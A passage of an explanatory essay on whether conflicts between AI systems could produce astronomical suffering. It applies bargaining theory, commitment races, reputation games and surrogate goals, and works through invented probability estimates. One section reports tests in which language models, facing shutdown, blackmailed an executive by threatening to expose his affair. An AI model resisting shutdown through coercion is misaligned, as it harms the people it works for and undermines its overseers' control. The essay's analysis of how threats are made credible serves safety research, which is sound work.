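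This objection loses force as the demand grows. Destruction can take at most everything the target has, so nobody would hand over everything to avoid it. Suffering can leave a target worse off, by its own values, than if it owned nothing. This gives a threatener an extra reason to choose suffering when it wants nearly everything rather than a small concession. Forethought worries about demands this large. It notes that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

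The threatener may also dislike suffering, which makes the threat worse for it to carry out. In the example, the threatener loses 10 units by creating 1,000 years of suffering, which hurts the suffering-averse target as much as losing 100. If the threatener dislikes suffering just 15% as much as that target does, it loses the equivalent of another 15 units, or 25 in total. The target then loses four units for each unit the threatener loses, the same ratio as with destruction. If the threatener dislikes suffering any more than that, destruction is the better threat.

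The scenario therefore needs one party to care much more about suffering than the other. In Forethought's illustration, one person cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and another doesn't care at all. Two AI systems that had both learned ordinary human values probably wouldn't differ this much about suffering in general, though each might care mainly about its own people and be willing to threaten the other's. A conflict between an aligned system and a misaligned one fits the scenario much better.

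Mazeika and colleagues found two trends in current models that slightly favour the sceptic. Larger models had more similar utilities, which would make big gaps between models' utilities rarer if the trend continued. Larger models also tended to be more averse to gaining power by coercion, although some capable models were exceptions. The researchers suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data, so it might disappear if future systems learn mostly in other ways, and it wouldn't apply to an alien civilisation.

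Other powerful parties could punish a threat of suffering. If they dislike suffering, the threatener has to take their expected retaliation into account. Parties that are indifferent to suffering might still punish extortion in case they are the next target, but they would have the same reason to punish a threat of destruction, so this wouldn't lead the threatener to threaten destruction instead of suffering. The other parties must also be able to reach the threatener and be willing to accept losses in a fight. A system of law could organise the punishment, but Forethought finds it far from obvious that all parties would agree to one that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would last.

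Together, these objections make the third step considerably less likely for an arbitrary pair of AI systems. They reduce its likelihood much less when the threatener is indifferent to suffering and wants a huge concession from a well-defended, suffering-averse target. It is hard to say how common such pairs would be, and there is little public research. Forethought says that it hasn't looked deeply into threats, and that people hesitate to publish on them because learning about the topic can make threats more likely.

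### Language models that made threats

There is some experimental evidence that AI systems may use threats. In tests that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025, models had access to the emails of a fictional company. Palat's *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude's blackmail behaviour?* describes how the emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. Models often threatened to expose the affair unless the executive dropped his plan.

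According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The behaviour was clearly not specific to one company's training.

The rates don't measure how often models would make threats in ordinary use. NDTV reported that the models had only two options, and the researchers had placed a damaging secret next to a reason to use it. The target was a human, and the threat was to expose the secret, which would have taken the model almost no effort. No model threatened to create suffering in other minds or had to choose between several kinds of threat. The experiments therefore show that models can recognise what a target fears and use it, as the third step requires, but not whether a system would ever prefer threatening suffering to making other threats.

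Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. If this is correct, the models were partly imitating a familiar story, and their behaviour is only weak evidence that they had weighed the advantages and disadvantages of a threat. A more capable system might weigh them properly and, in the test scenario, either choose blackmail for better reasons or see that it was likely to backfire.

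Anthropic also reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in its tests, according to Mint's *Anthropic fixes its 'evil' AI problem, explains why Claude resorted to blackmail*. Training a model to give principled advice to people in ethically difficult situations cut the rate to 3%. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, reduced such misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

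These are Anthropic's own results, and the company cautions that its auditing methods can't yet rule out a model taking harmful actions on its own. But the results suggest that developers can train away a tendency to make threats, at least in situations like the ones they test. However, the conflict scenario requires only one AI that makes threats, and that AI could come from a developer that never tried to train the tendency away.

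## Why capable systems might fail to reach a bargain

Once one system has threatened another with suffering, both have a reason to settle, but the fourth step requires that they fail to do so. Political scientists have studied how states fail to settle their conflicts, and much of the work on AI conflict builds on that research.

### Why rational parties fight at all

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states go to war when war is costly for both sides. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

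In general, let *p* be the probability that state A wins, and let *a* and *b* be the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. If both states are neutral about risk, they prefer peace to war whenever A's share *x* satisfies

p − a < x < p + b

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is the total losses from the war, so a more destructive conflict leaves more room for a deal. To explain a war, we therefore need to know why the two sides couldn't find a deal inside the range, or couldn't rely on each other to keep it, and not just that a state expected to gain from fighting. Fearon discusses three possible reasons.

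The states may have private information. If each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. They could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a state that reveals its plans may lose the advantage they gave it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. The Japanese knew much more about the quality of their own army, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe their claims about it, and explaining how Japan planned to win could have ruined the plan. The homeowner and the builder could also end up in court if the builder alone knew how strong his evidence was.

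The states may also be unable to commit to an agreement. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins with a probability of 80%. A surprise attack is then worth 80 − 20 = $60, and no split gives both states that much. Both would prefer an even split to a war, but neither can trust the other to stick to it. A similar problem arises when one state is growing stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise, so its rival may prefer to fight now. The rival may fear the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack. This could be a serious problem in an AI race, where automated research might turn a lead of a few weeks into a decisive one.

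Finally, the stakes may be indivisible. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold at a time. Fearon finds this reason less convincing, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere. The candidates could even have taken turns on the throne, though probably no one thought to propose it.

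### The causes of conflict between AI systems

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022) extended Fearon's analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems with broad abilities. There are two ways such systems could end up in a conflict that humans would consider harmful. The conflict might not harm the systems' own interests, so that no agreement exists which all of them prefer to fighting. Or it might harm their interests too, but they might be capable enough to fight without being capable enough to avoid it.

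Clifton gives three main causes of bargaining failure between systems that maximise expected utility and do prefer to avoid conflict, all else equal. The first two are Fearon's informational and commitment problems. Indivisible stakes are mostly a commitment problem too, because two countries could draw lots for a holy site, but the loser has no reason to hand it over unless something binds it to.

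The remaining cause is miscoordination, where a peaceful solution is available but each party guesses wrongly about what the other will do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If each thinks the other is likely enough to swerve, it is rational for both to drive straight, and they crash. This can happen even if they have no secrets about their cars or how much they fear a crash, because they are still uncertain about each other's strategy.

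Clifton argues informally that this list is complete except for a few implausible cases. In one of these, a system refuses to cooperate because its counterpart might punish cooperators.

The other possibility is that conflict doesn't leave the systems worse off by their own preferences. A purely spiteful system prefers whatever outcome is worst for its rival. An unforgiving one would rather punish its rival indefinitely than accept any settlement but the one it prefers. Clifton considers such extremes quite unlikely, but milder versions can make the other causes of conflict more dangerous by shrinking the range of deals both sides would accept.

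Suppose the two states in Fearon's $100 example are spiteful, and each counts a dollar lost by the other as 50 cents gained for itself. War leaves each with $30 on average, which it values at 30 − 15 = 15 because the other state also has $30. A share of *x* dollars in a peaceful split is worth *x* − 0.5(100 − *x*), which exceeds 15 only if *x* is above about 43. The range of shares that both states prefer to war therefore shrinks from between 30 and 70 to between about 43 and 57. If each state counts the other's loss at its full value, the range disappears.

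Developers could accidentally give a system a preference for harming its opponents. If training rewards a system for doing better than its opponents, the system can gain by sacrificing some of its own performance to reduce theirs. A system that learns from human behaviour might also copy biases that make people worse negotiators than they would like to be. A risk-seeking system will demand more and accept a higher chance of a fight.

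### A threat that the target refuses 60% of the time

Private information can lead a target to refuse a threat even when both parties have ordinary preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target would lose 100 units from a threatened act with probability 0.4, or 20 units with probability 0.6, and only the target knows which. The threatener has committed itself to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, and would lose 5 units by doing so. We assume that the target pays if the demand is no higher than its loss.

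If the threatener demands 20, the target always pays, and the threatener earns 20. If the threatener demands 100, only a target that would lose 100 pays, and the threatener earns on average

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 5 = 40 − 3 = 37

No other demand earns more. A demand of 60, for instance, also works only on a target that would lose 100, and earns just 0.4 × 60 − 3 = 21. The threatener therefore demands 100, and the target refuses 60% of the time. When it refuses, the target loses 20 and the threatener loses 5, although any payment below 20 would have left both better off.

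The threatener's choice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. It would still demand 100 as long as the probability of the higher loss was above about 24%, or, at the original probability of 40%, as long as acting reduced its payoff by less than about 33 units. Greater intelligence alone wouldn't remove the problem, because the threatener and the target that refuses have both calculated correctly.

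The target could announce that it would lose only 20, but this wouldn't help, because a target that would lose 100 has reason to announce the same thing. Fearon similarly proves that in his own model, statements with no direct effect on payoffs don't change the demand or the risk of war. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

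Suppose instead that the target can prove how much it would lose. A target that would lose 20 proves it, and the threatener demands 20. If a target offers no proof, the threatener infers that the target would lose 100 and demands 100. In both cases the target accepts the demand, so refusals no longer occur.

| Situation | Demand | Probability of refusal | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
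| No proof possible | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| No proof possible | 100 | 60% | 37 |
| Target can prove its loss | 20 or 100, matching the loss | 0% | 52 |

The last figure is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20. The target that would lose 20 gains nothing by proving it, since it loses 20 whether it pays or refuses. The threatener can give it a reason to prove it by promising to demand only 15 from any target that does. The threatener would then earn 49, which is still more than 37.

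Disclosure prevents the executed threats in this example, but it also makes threatening more profitable. A threatener that expected other parties to punish it by 45 units for making any threat wouldn't make one if it could earn only 37, but it might if it could earn 49 or 52. Clifton raises a related worry that systems that become somewhat better at making credible commitments may commit to carrying out threats more often. Total losses from conflict could then rise, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate them.

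### Refusing every threat

A target could also protect itself by never giving in to threats. If the threatener knows this, it has no reason to make a threat, because it could only lose 5 units by doing so. The target doesn't necessarily have to refuse every time, as long as it refuses often enough to make threats unprofitable.

How often that is depends on the size of the demand and the cost of acting. If the threatener demands *d* and loses *c* when it acts, it breaks even when the probability of refusal is

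d / (d + c)

If a threatener demands 100 units and would lose 5 by carrying out its threat, it breaks even when the target refuses about 95% of the time. A target that refused 90% of the time would therefore still attract threats, and nine out of ten of them would fail. If the threatener would lose 100 units by acting, it would break even at a refusal rate of 50%.

If a threat would take a lot of resources to carry out, a rational threatener won't make it unless it thinks the target will probably give in. This makes a refusal less likely, which supports the sceptics. Their argument is much weaker when the threatener wants nearly everything the target has, because so large a gain can justify a high risk of refusal, even if causing the suffering would use a lot of resources.

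A policy of refusing threats also deters a threatener only if the threatener learns of it before committing to the threat. Suppose the threatener believes that 90% of targets never pay and 10% would pay 100 units, but can't tell them apart. If it loses 5 units when a target refuses, threatening one at random earns 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units on average, so it makes the threat. A target that sincerely refuses all threats could then end up worse off than if it had paid.

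### Races to commit first

The target of a threat has reason to announce early that it will never give in, but the threatener has the same incentive to commit early, before the target has adopted that policy. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this can lead two clever systems into commitments that are terrible for both.

His argument is about consequentialists, agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten someone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat if refusing would be worse and it isn't too worried about its reputation. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force a consequentialist opponent to swerve. If both drivers throw away their wheels before looking at each other, they crash.

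In this race, what each agent knows about the other when it commits matters more than clock time. Two systems on opposite sides of the galaxy could commit a thousand years apart and still do so in ignorance of each other, if no information had passed between them. Thinking for longer helps an agent choose a better commitment, but in the meantime it may learn that a rival has already committed, and then find it best to give in.

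Even agents that only want to resist bullying could end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. When the systems meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

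The two definitions can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose system A values a share *x* of the resources at *x*, while B values its own share at the square root of that share, because extra resources are less useful to it once it has plenty. The Nash solution gives A about 67% and B about 33%, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 62% and B about 38%. If A insists on its Nash share and B on its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to about 105%. They could fight over the extra 5% even though both had tried to be fair.

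One reply to Kokotajlo is that clever systems would see the danger and choose better commitments. He answers that the advantage of committing early pushes them to do so before they have thought enough. Another reply is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare in human society. He answers that an AI system could bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by altering its own code. It may also worry less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to deal with many other powerful agents. These are good reasons not to rely on the human record, but they don't show how often commitment races would end badly. Kokotajlo doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome, and says he isn't certain that this is a big problem.

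A 2025 LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), argues that an agent need not rush to commit, because it can refuse to look at its rival's commitment until it has finished making its own. The post also proposes a rule to keep small disagreements from becoming wars. In its example, two parties dividing a pie each commit to a 51% share. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so they lose only 6% of the pie between them.

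Under the same rule, system A above keeps about 57% and system B about 28%. They lose 15% of the resources, which is bad but much better than a war that destroys everything. The rule works less well when the demands overlap more. If both parties demand 60%, each gets only 20%. The post assumes that superintelligent agents would predict each other well enough to avoid such a large overlap.

Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by adding an exception that lets it yield to a rival that committed rigidly without knowing about the exception. Yielding avoids a fight, and the exception can't have encouraged the rival's commitment because the rival didn't know about it. But if agents add this exception, rigid commitments can become advantageous again and the race may return. The author still thought the rule might stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster,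 which is a more modest and more plausible claim than the one in the title.

### The case for expecting agreement

There are still good reasons to expect capable AI systems to bargain better than states do. Clifton mentions that they could let rivals inspect copies of themselves. If a system doesn't want to reveal everything, copies of both parties could examine each other and send back only the information needed for a deal. The target in the earlier example could then prove how much it would lose without exposing a weakness in its defences. Systems could also bind themselves to a treaty by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry it out.

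Conditional commitments would help with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two parties does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each system committed to cooperating only if the other had made the same commitment, neither could gain by betraying the other. Clifton cites a more general result for cases without private information. If the parties can make conditional commitments and use a shared lottery, then any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium.

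This result shows only that good agreements can be stable once the parties have reached them. There may be many such agreements, and each party will prefer a different one, so two systems could both be willing to cooperate and still fight over the terms. Anthony DiGiovanni makes this distinction between cooperation and bargaining in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He also argues that even with conditional commitments, each party still has an incentive to limit how much its decision depends on the other's, which can lead to incompatible demands.

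DiGiovanni thinks the usual arguments that smart agents will avoid catastrophic conflict are overconfident, but he still expects that such agents will probably avoid it overall. Sceptics of the risk can therefore claim some support from a researcher whose organisation works on preventing such conflicts. However, he gives no number, and "probably" could leave a substantial chance of failure.

### What could prevent agreement

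The methods for avoiding conflict may not be available in time. Early in a race between AI systems, building a successor that rivals can inspect could be slow and difficult, and a developer that stopped to do it might fall dangerously far behind. Systems might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other's code or redesign themselves. Clifton thinks such early systems might not be much better than humans at solving informational and commitment problems.

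Tests of how current models bargain would be useful evidence here. Anthropic's blackmail experiments had a human target, so they are weak evidence about whether two AI systems would reach a settlement. DiGiovanni (2026) plans more relevant tests in *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning*. They would look for behaviour and reasoning in models that are incompatible with safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), the protection against conflict that CLR studies. An example is supporting a commitment that would later rule out an SPI. The tests are still only planned, so they haven't yet produced results on how often models make these mistakes.

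Some obstacles could remain for very advanced systems. Finding out how willing a large and complicated civilisation is to fight might require simulations that take a lot of computation. Its rival might also struggle to check that the information it received was genuine. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies how hard it is to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. It gives efficient algorithms for some cases and shows that others are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Because this result concerns the worst cases, it doesn't show that the bargaining problems AI systems actually face would be that hard, or that the systems would need an exact answer.

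Incompatible commitments are a harder problem for the optimistic case, because better disclosure can't help a party that bound itself before looking at what the other side disclosed. Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks, in which the parties agree to bargain again if their commitments clash. The fallbacks could also clash, but each additional round gives the parties another chance to avoid a fight.

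Another proposal, the surrogate goal, would make a failed bargain less harmful. A target could adopt a new goal that makes it treat a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it treats a threat to create suffering. If the threatener then threatens to simulate clouds and the target refuses, the fourth step would still happen, but it would produce simulated clouds instead of suffering.

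The pressures of a race are strongest early on, and later systems, with far more resources, should have better ways to prove their intentions. But the two systems in Kokotajlo's example bind themselves long before they meet. A rash early commitment that a system can't undo could still cause a conflict after the system has become much wiser and acquired the resources of many stars.

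## Carrying out the threat, and on what scale

Once the builder has refused, the homeowner gains nothing by going to court. Similarly, a threatener that would lose 5 units by carrying out its threat will not do so if it considers only future consequences. Bargaining can therefore fail completely without causing any suffering, so the fifth step needs its own explanation.

The target can make the same calculation before it answers. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes bargainers as adversaries who watch each other and consider what expectations their own actions will create. It includes out-of-court settlements, like the one the homeowner wanted from the builder. The homeowner has to make the builder expect a lawsuit that the homeowner would rather not bring. Announcing the lawsuit doesn't help much, just as a target's statement of how much it would lose doesn't prove the amount.

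### Reasons to act after a refusal

Before the target answers, the threatener can make itself unable to back down, like the driver in Chicken who throws away the steering wheel. A less drastic method is to stake something valuable that it forfeits if it backs down. If the stake is worth 8 units and carrying out the threat would use up 5, the threatener loses less by carrying it out. The stake has to be worth more than the threat would use up, so a threat that would take a large share of the threatener's resources needs an even larger stake, or a change to the threatener itself that makes backing down impossible.

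Even a commitment of this kind may be reversible. After a refusal, both parties would gain by cancelling it, because the target would escape the harm and the threatener would save 5 units. If a third party holds the stake and will return it when both ask, the commitment is worth very little. A threatener that foresees this will look for a commitment that nobody can cancel, but it then could not correct a mistake either.

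A threatener may also act for the sake of its reputation. Suppose it expects to threaten ten more targets, all of whom will hear how it treated this one. If it acts now, each of them becomes 2 percentage points more likely to pay the 40 units it will demand. On average, acting returns

10 × 0.02 × 40 = 8

units, against a cost of 5. These numbers are an illustration, and small changes to them reverse the result. With six later targets the return is only 4.8, and the threatener does better to back down.

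Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, also counts reputation effects and third parties' reactions as part of what a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. If other powers were appalled and stopped trade worth 4 units to the threatener, carrying out the threat would lose it 9 units in total and would no longer be worthwhile, even with ten later targets.

A threatener that wants to punish defiance has a reason to carry out its threat even if no one else is watching. If it values revenge on a defiant target at 6 units, it will give up 5 units to get it. A system without this wish might still benefit if its targets can't tell that it lacks the wish, and this matters for reputation.

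### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten found a flaw in the simple argument from reputation. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain it with a game between a chain store and a series of rivals. The store has a monopoly in several markets, and each rival in turn decides whether to enter one of them. If a rival enters, the store can accept the competition and earn 0 in that market, or start a price war and lose 1. It earns more than 1 in any market the rival stays out of.

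Selten reasoned backwards from the last market, where the store has no later rivals to scare off and so won't fight. The last rival therefore enters. A price war in the market before that can't deter the last rival, so the store has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first market, so every rival enters and the store never fights. Most people would instead expect the store to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest.

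The same reasoning applies to the ten later targets in the reputation example. If they all know that the threatener dislikes carrying out threats and that the tenth target is the last, the tenth will refuse whatever happened before. The ninth, expecting this, will refuse too, and so on back to the first. Carrying out the threat against the current target then can't make any of them more likely to give in, so the 2-percentage-point increase disappears.

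Kreps and Wilson showed that a slight doubt is enough to make reputation matter again. In their version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the store prefers a price war to accepting competition. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight, because accepting a single rival would reveal that it is ordinary. Suppose a rival gains 0.5 if it enters unopposed and loses 0.5 in a price war. If the rivals initially think there is a 10% chance that the store prefers to fight, all but the last three stay out, however many markets there are. If they think the chance is only one in a thousand, the formula implies that all but the last nine stay out.

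Even an AI system that doesn't enjoy punishing anyone will therefore behave as if it did, if its targets can't rule out that it does and it expects enough later encounters. This weakens the sceptic's argument that hardly any systems would want to inflict suffering.

The argument from reputation is weaker if targets can inspect the threatener's goals, because Selten's reasoning applies again once they know that it has no wish to punish. The threatener could refuse inspection to keep them uncertain. It could also welcome inspection if it has made a commitment it can't cancel, since the targets would then see that the commitment is real. Better inspection would make threateners less likely to carry out threats for the sake of reputation, but it could make commitments more effective.

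### How certain execution can make execution rare

The store in Kreps and Wilson's game seldom has to fight, because its readiness to do so keeps most rivals away. With the 10% suspicion, their strategies imply an average of 0.5 to 0.7 price wars over the entire series, depending on how much the store earns from an unchallenged market. Any price wars happen in the last three markets.

The same selection effect applies to threats. The more certain a target is that the threatener will act, the more reason it has to comply, so targets may seldom refuse a threatener that would surely act. Suppose a threatener demands 40 units from targets that would each lose between 50 and 150 units if it acted, with every loss in that range equally likely. A target complies if its loss, multiplied by the probability that the threatener acts, is more than 40.

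| Probability that the threatener acts after a refusal | Share of targets that refuse | Share of threats that end in execution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 15% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% |

With these invented numbers, threats are carried out most often when they are credible enough to be dangerous but not enough to persuade the target. Multiplying the 100% refusal rate at the top of the table by the near-certain execution at the bottom would be a mistake, because the two figures apply to different threateners.

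However, a threatener that is certain to act has little reason to demand only 40. As in the earlier example with private information, it can earn more from a demand that some targets refuse. If acting costs it 5 units, the best demand is 72.5. About 22% of the targets then refuse, and it carries out the threat against all who do. It still earns 55 units on average, compared with 40 from the smaller demand. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares such a threatener to a poker player who can see only their own cards.

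The selection effect also fails if the target doesn't learn of the threatener's commitment in time, doesn't believe it, or has already bound itself to refuse. A target bound in this way can't give in, even if the threat is certain to be carried out. A threatener that enjoys punishing might also set its demands so high that it expects a refusal.

Targets can have reputations to protect too. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, a single rival has several chances to enter, and the store is also unsure about the rival's payoffs. The two may then fight a long price war, each hoping the other will give up first, even if it is virtually certain from the start that both will lose money in the short run. Similarly, a target that expects many more threats could accept terrible harm now to show later threateners that it won't give in.

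### Directing threats at something harmless

The surrogate goals described earlier would make a threat less harmful if carried out, even if the threatener is just as likely to act. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a target that adopts the goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The target may still hand over its money to prevent the sphere, so the method doesn't protect it from extortion.

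*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in language models. It used 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to hurt the person the model serves or to burn an equal amount of money. The model was supposed to give in equally often in both cases. Simply explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked best, closely followed by a method that split the task into separate prompts. One prompt had the model detect a threat to burn money, another had it rewrite that as a threat to hurt the person, and a third had it respond to the rewritten threat, without mentioning surrogate goals.

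The researchers also checked whether the models had begun to care about burning money when nobody was making a threat. In 1,216 such scenarios, the method with separate prompts changed behaviour by at most 1 to 5%, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. These results are encouraging for fairly old models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the experiments tested only the target, not whether a threatener would threaten to burn money when it could threaten the original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if the target cares equally about both threats, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. They suggest making the target slightly less likely to give in to the original threat.

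A slight difference may not be enough if the threatener privately knows that the original threat is easier for it to carry out. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann says the target could make the surrogate threat more attractive, but that this would worsen the target's bargaining position. He also sees a problem with credibility. We can tell that people care about survival because we see them avoid death, but a well-designed surrogate goal doesn't affect everyday behaviour, so it leaves no such evidence. This problem might disappear if AI systems can show each other their goals directly.

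### How much suffering an executed threat could create

Carrying out the threat can mean anything from a brief demonstration to a project that occupies many stars, so the sixth step is better treated as a range of outcomes with different probabilities than as a yes or no. The amount of suffering depends on the resources the threatener controls, the share it uses for the threat, how long it continues and how much suffering each unit of resources produces.

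The share of its resources that a threatener spends on carrying out a threat depends partly on why it does so. If it acts only for its reputation, it won't spend more than it expects to gain from later threats. Suppose it will have ten later targets, carrying out this threat makes each of them 2 percentage points more likely to give in, and each concession would be worth 5% of its present resources. The expected gain is then 10 × 0.02 × 5%, or 1% of its resources, so it would spend at most that much. This limit wouldn't apply to a threatener that had bound itself to spend half its resources, or to one that valued revenge more than any other use of them.

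An astronomical threat might also take a long time to carry out, which gives the threatener many opportunities to stop. Each further year of suffering uses some of its resources. If the target can end the suffering by giving in, the two may settle after a small part of the threatened harm. If the threat was purely a punishment for refusing, the threatener gains nothing from the target by continuing. It may continue anyway to preserve its reputation, because an observer that saw it stop halfway would take its next threat less seriously.

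Whether the conflict comes before or after expansion into space probably matters more than the share. Sotala and Gloor cite one published estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds, and another that humanity could eventually colonise tens of millions of galaxies. They point out that with that many minds, even a small fraction living in hellish conditions would suffer vastly more than everyone in Earth's history.

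Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If a threatener could use light as efficiently as the first estimate assumes, 1% of the light reaching Earth would run about 45 trillion minds, hundreds of times the number of humans who have ever lived. Systems in an early race would have much worse technology. At a millionth of that efficiency, 1% of Earth's light would run about 45 million minds. After expansion, 1% of one star's output would run 10^17 minds at this lower efficiency, roughly a million times the number of humans who have ever lived. These figures assume that digital minds can suffer.

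A system that commits to a threat early could still carry it out much later, when it has the resources of many stars. But it would have to survive the conflict, expand despite any rivals that want to stop it, and keep the commitment intact until then. A large early threat is therefore less likely to end in astronomical suffering than a similar threat by a power that already controls those resources.

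### What a small share could do to the value of the future

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill discussed executed threats in August 2025, in Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*. They argue that even a small share of resources spent on executed threats could cancel most of the future's value on many moral views. Suppose a civilisation uses a share *x* of its resources for executed threats and the rest for good things, and that each unit spent on threats does *w* times as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good. Compared with a future that has no executed threats, the value is

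(1 − x) − w × x

If *x* is 1%, the future keeps 98% of its value when *w* is 1 and none when *w* is 99. The same asymmetries between suffering and happiness that expose a target to threats could make the ratio *w* that high. If threats use up 30% of all resources, the future loses 60% of its value even when *w* is 1.

The formula doesn't fit views that put a limit on how much value good things can add up to. Suppose bad things count separately and have an equally large limit. A very rich civilisation could reach the upper limit with most of its resources and the lower limit with the few it uses for threats, so the two would cancel out. If bad things have no limit, the future could be worse than an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future would still be likely, despite some executed threats, on a view that adds goods and bads together before applying the limit and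 doesn't give bads much extra weight.

These conclusions assume that executed threats take up a "small but meaningful fraction" of future resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who say they haven't studied threats closely, don't estimate how likely this is. Their argument is a reason to care how likely executed threats are, but it isn't evidence that the probability is high.

In his Forethought summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill warns that the future could end up "worse than nothing" unless someone prevents threats. He still thinks partial moral agreement and trade make the future's expected value comfortably more than 1% of the best achievable value, at least if one leaves s-risks aside, which he calls "a big caveat".

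### Where the threshold lies

How likely an executed threat is to count as an s-risk depends on how much suffering counts as "astronomical". The table below assigns invented probabilities to five outcomes, assuming that a threatener has carried out its threat using 1% of the energy available to it. High efficiency is the efficiency assumed in the estimate of 10^25 minds per star, and low efficiency is a millionth of that. The last row assumes ten million galaxies with 100 billion stars each.

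| Energy available to the threatener | Minds that suffer | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight on Earth, low efficiency | 45 million | 50% |
| Sunlight on Earth, high efficiency | 45 trillion | 20% |
| One star, low efficiency | 10^17 | 15% |
| One star, high efficiency | 10^23 | 10% |
| All reachable galaxies, high efficiency | 10^41 | 5% |

If an outcome counts as astronomical when more than 100 billion minds suffer, roughly the number of humans who have ever lived, then all but the first row qualify and the sixth step has a probability of 50%. Counting animals too might raise the threshold a billionfold, to 10^20 minds (another invented figure). Only the last two rows exceed that, so the probability falls to 15%. It falls to 5% if the suffering must involve a noticeable share of all the resources civilisation could reach, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument.

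If the first five steps had a combined probability of 1%, the whole conflict scenario would have a probability of 0.5%, 0.15% or 0.05%, depending on the threshold. Two people who agreed about what might happen could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of ten because they used different thresholds.

Sotala and Gloor also distinguish astronomical suffering from a "net suffering outcome", in which, at some point in time, more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than mostly with happiness. An executed threat that used 1% of all resources wouldn't cause a net suffering outcome if most of the rest supported happy people, but it could if the rest went to projects that involved almost no conscious minds. Their third category covers futures in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones over all the generations that will ever live. A threat carried out for a limited time might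 produce a net suffering outcome without meeting that condition.

The threshold matters much less for someone who wants to minimise expected suffering. Almost all the expected victims in the table are in the last row, so moving the threshold from 100 billion minds to 10^20 changes the probability a lot but hardly changes the expected number of victims above it. Halving the last row's probability would roughly halve that number. The last row's probability also has the least evidence behind it, because it depends on technology, space settlement and commitments that nobody has observed.

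## Published probabilities and what they imply

We can estimate the probability of the conflict scenario by multiplying the probabilities of its six steps, or we can start from what people have written about the probability of s-risks as a whole, which isn't much. Someone who answered a question about s-risks on the Effective Altruism Forum knew of no estimates, "at least not public ones". There are a few rough comparisons, but nobody seems to have published a probability for the whole conflict scenario, and no forecasting platform or panel seems to have published one for s-risks.

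### Guesses about s-risks as a whole

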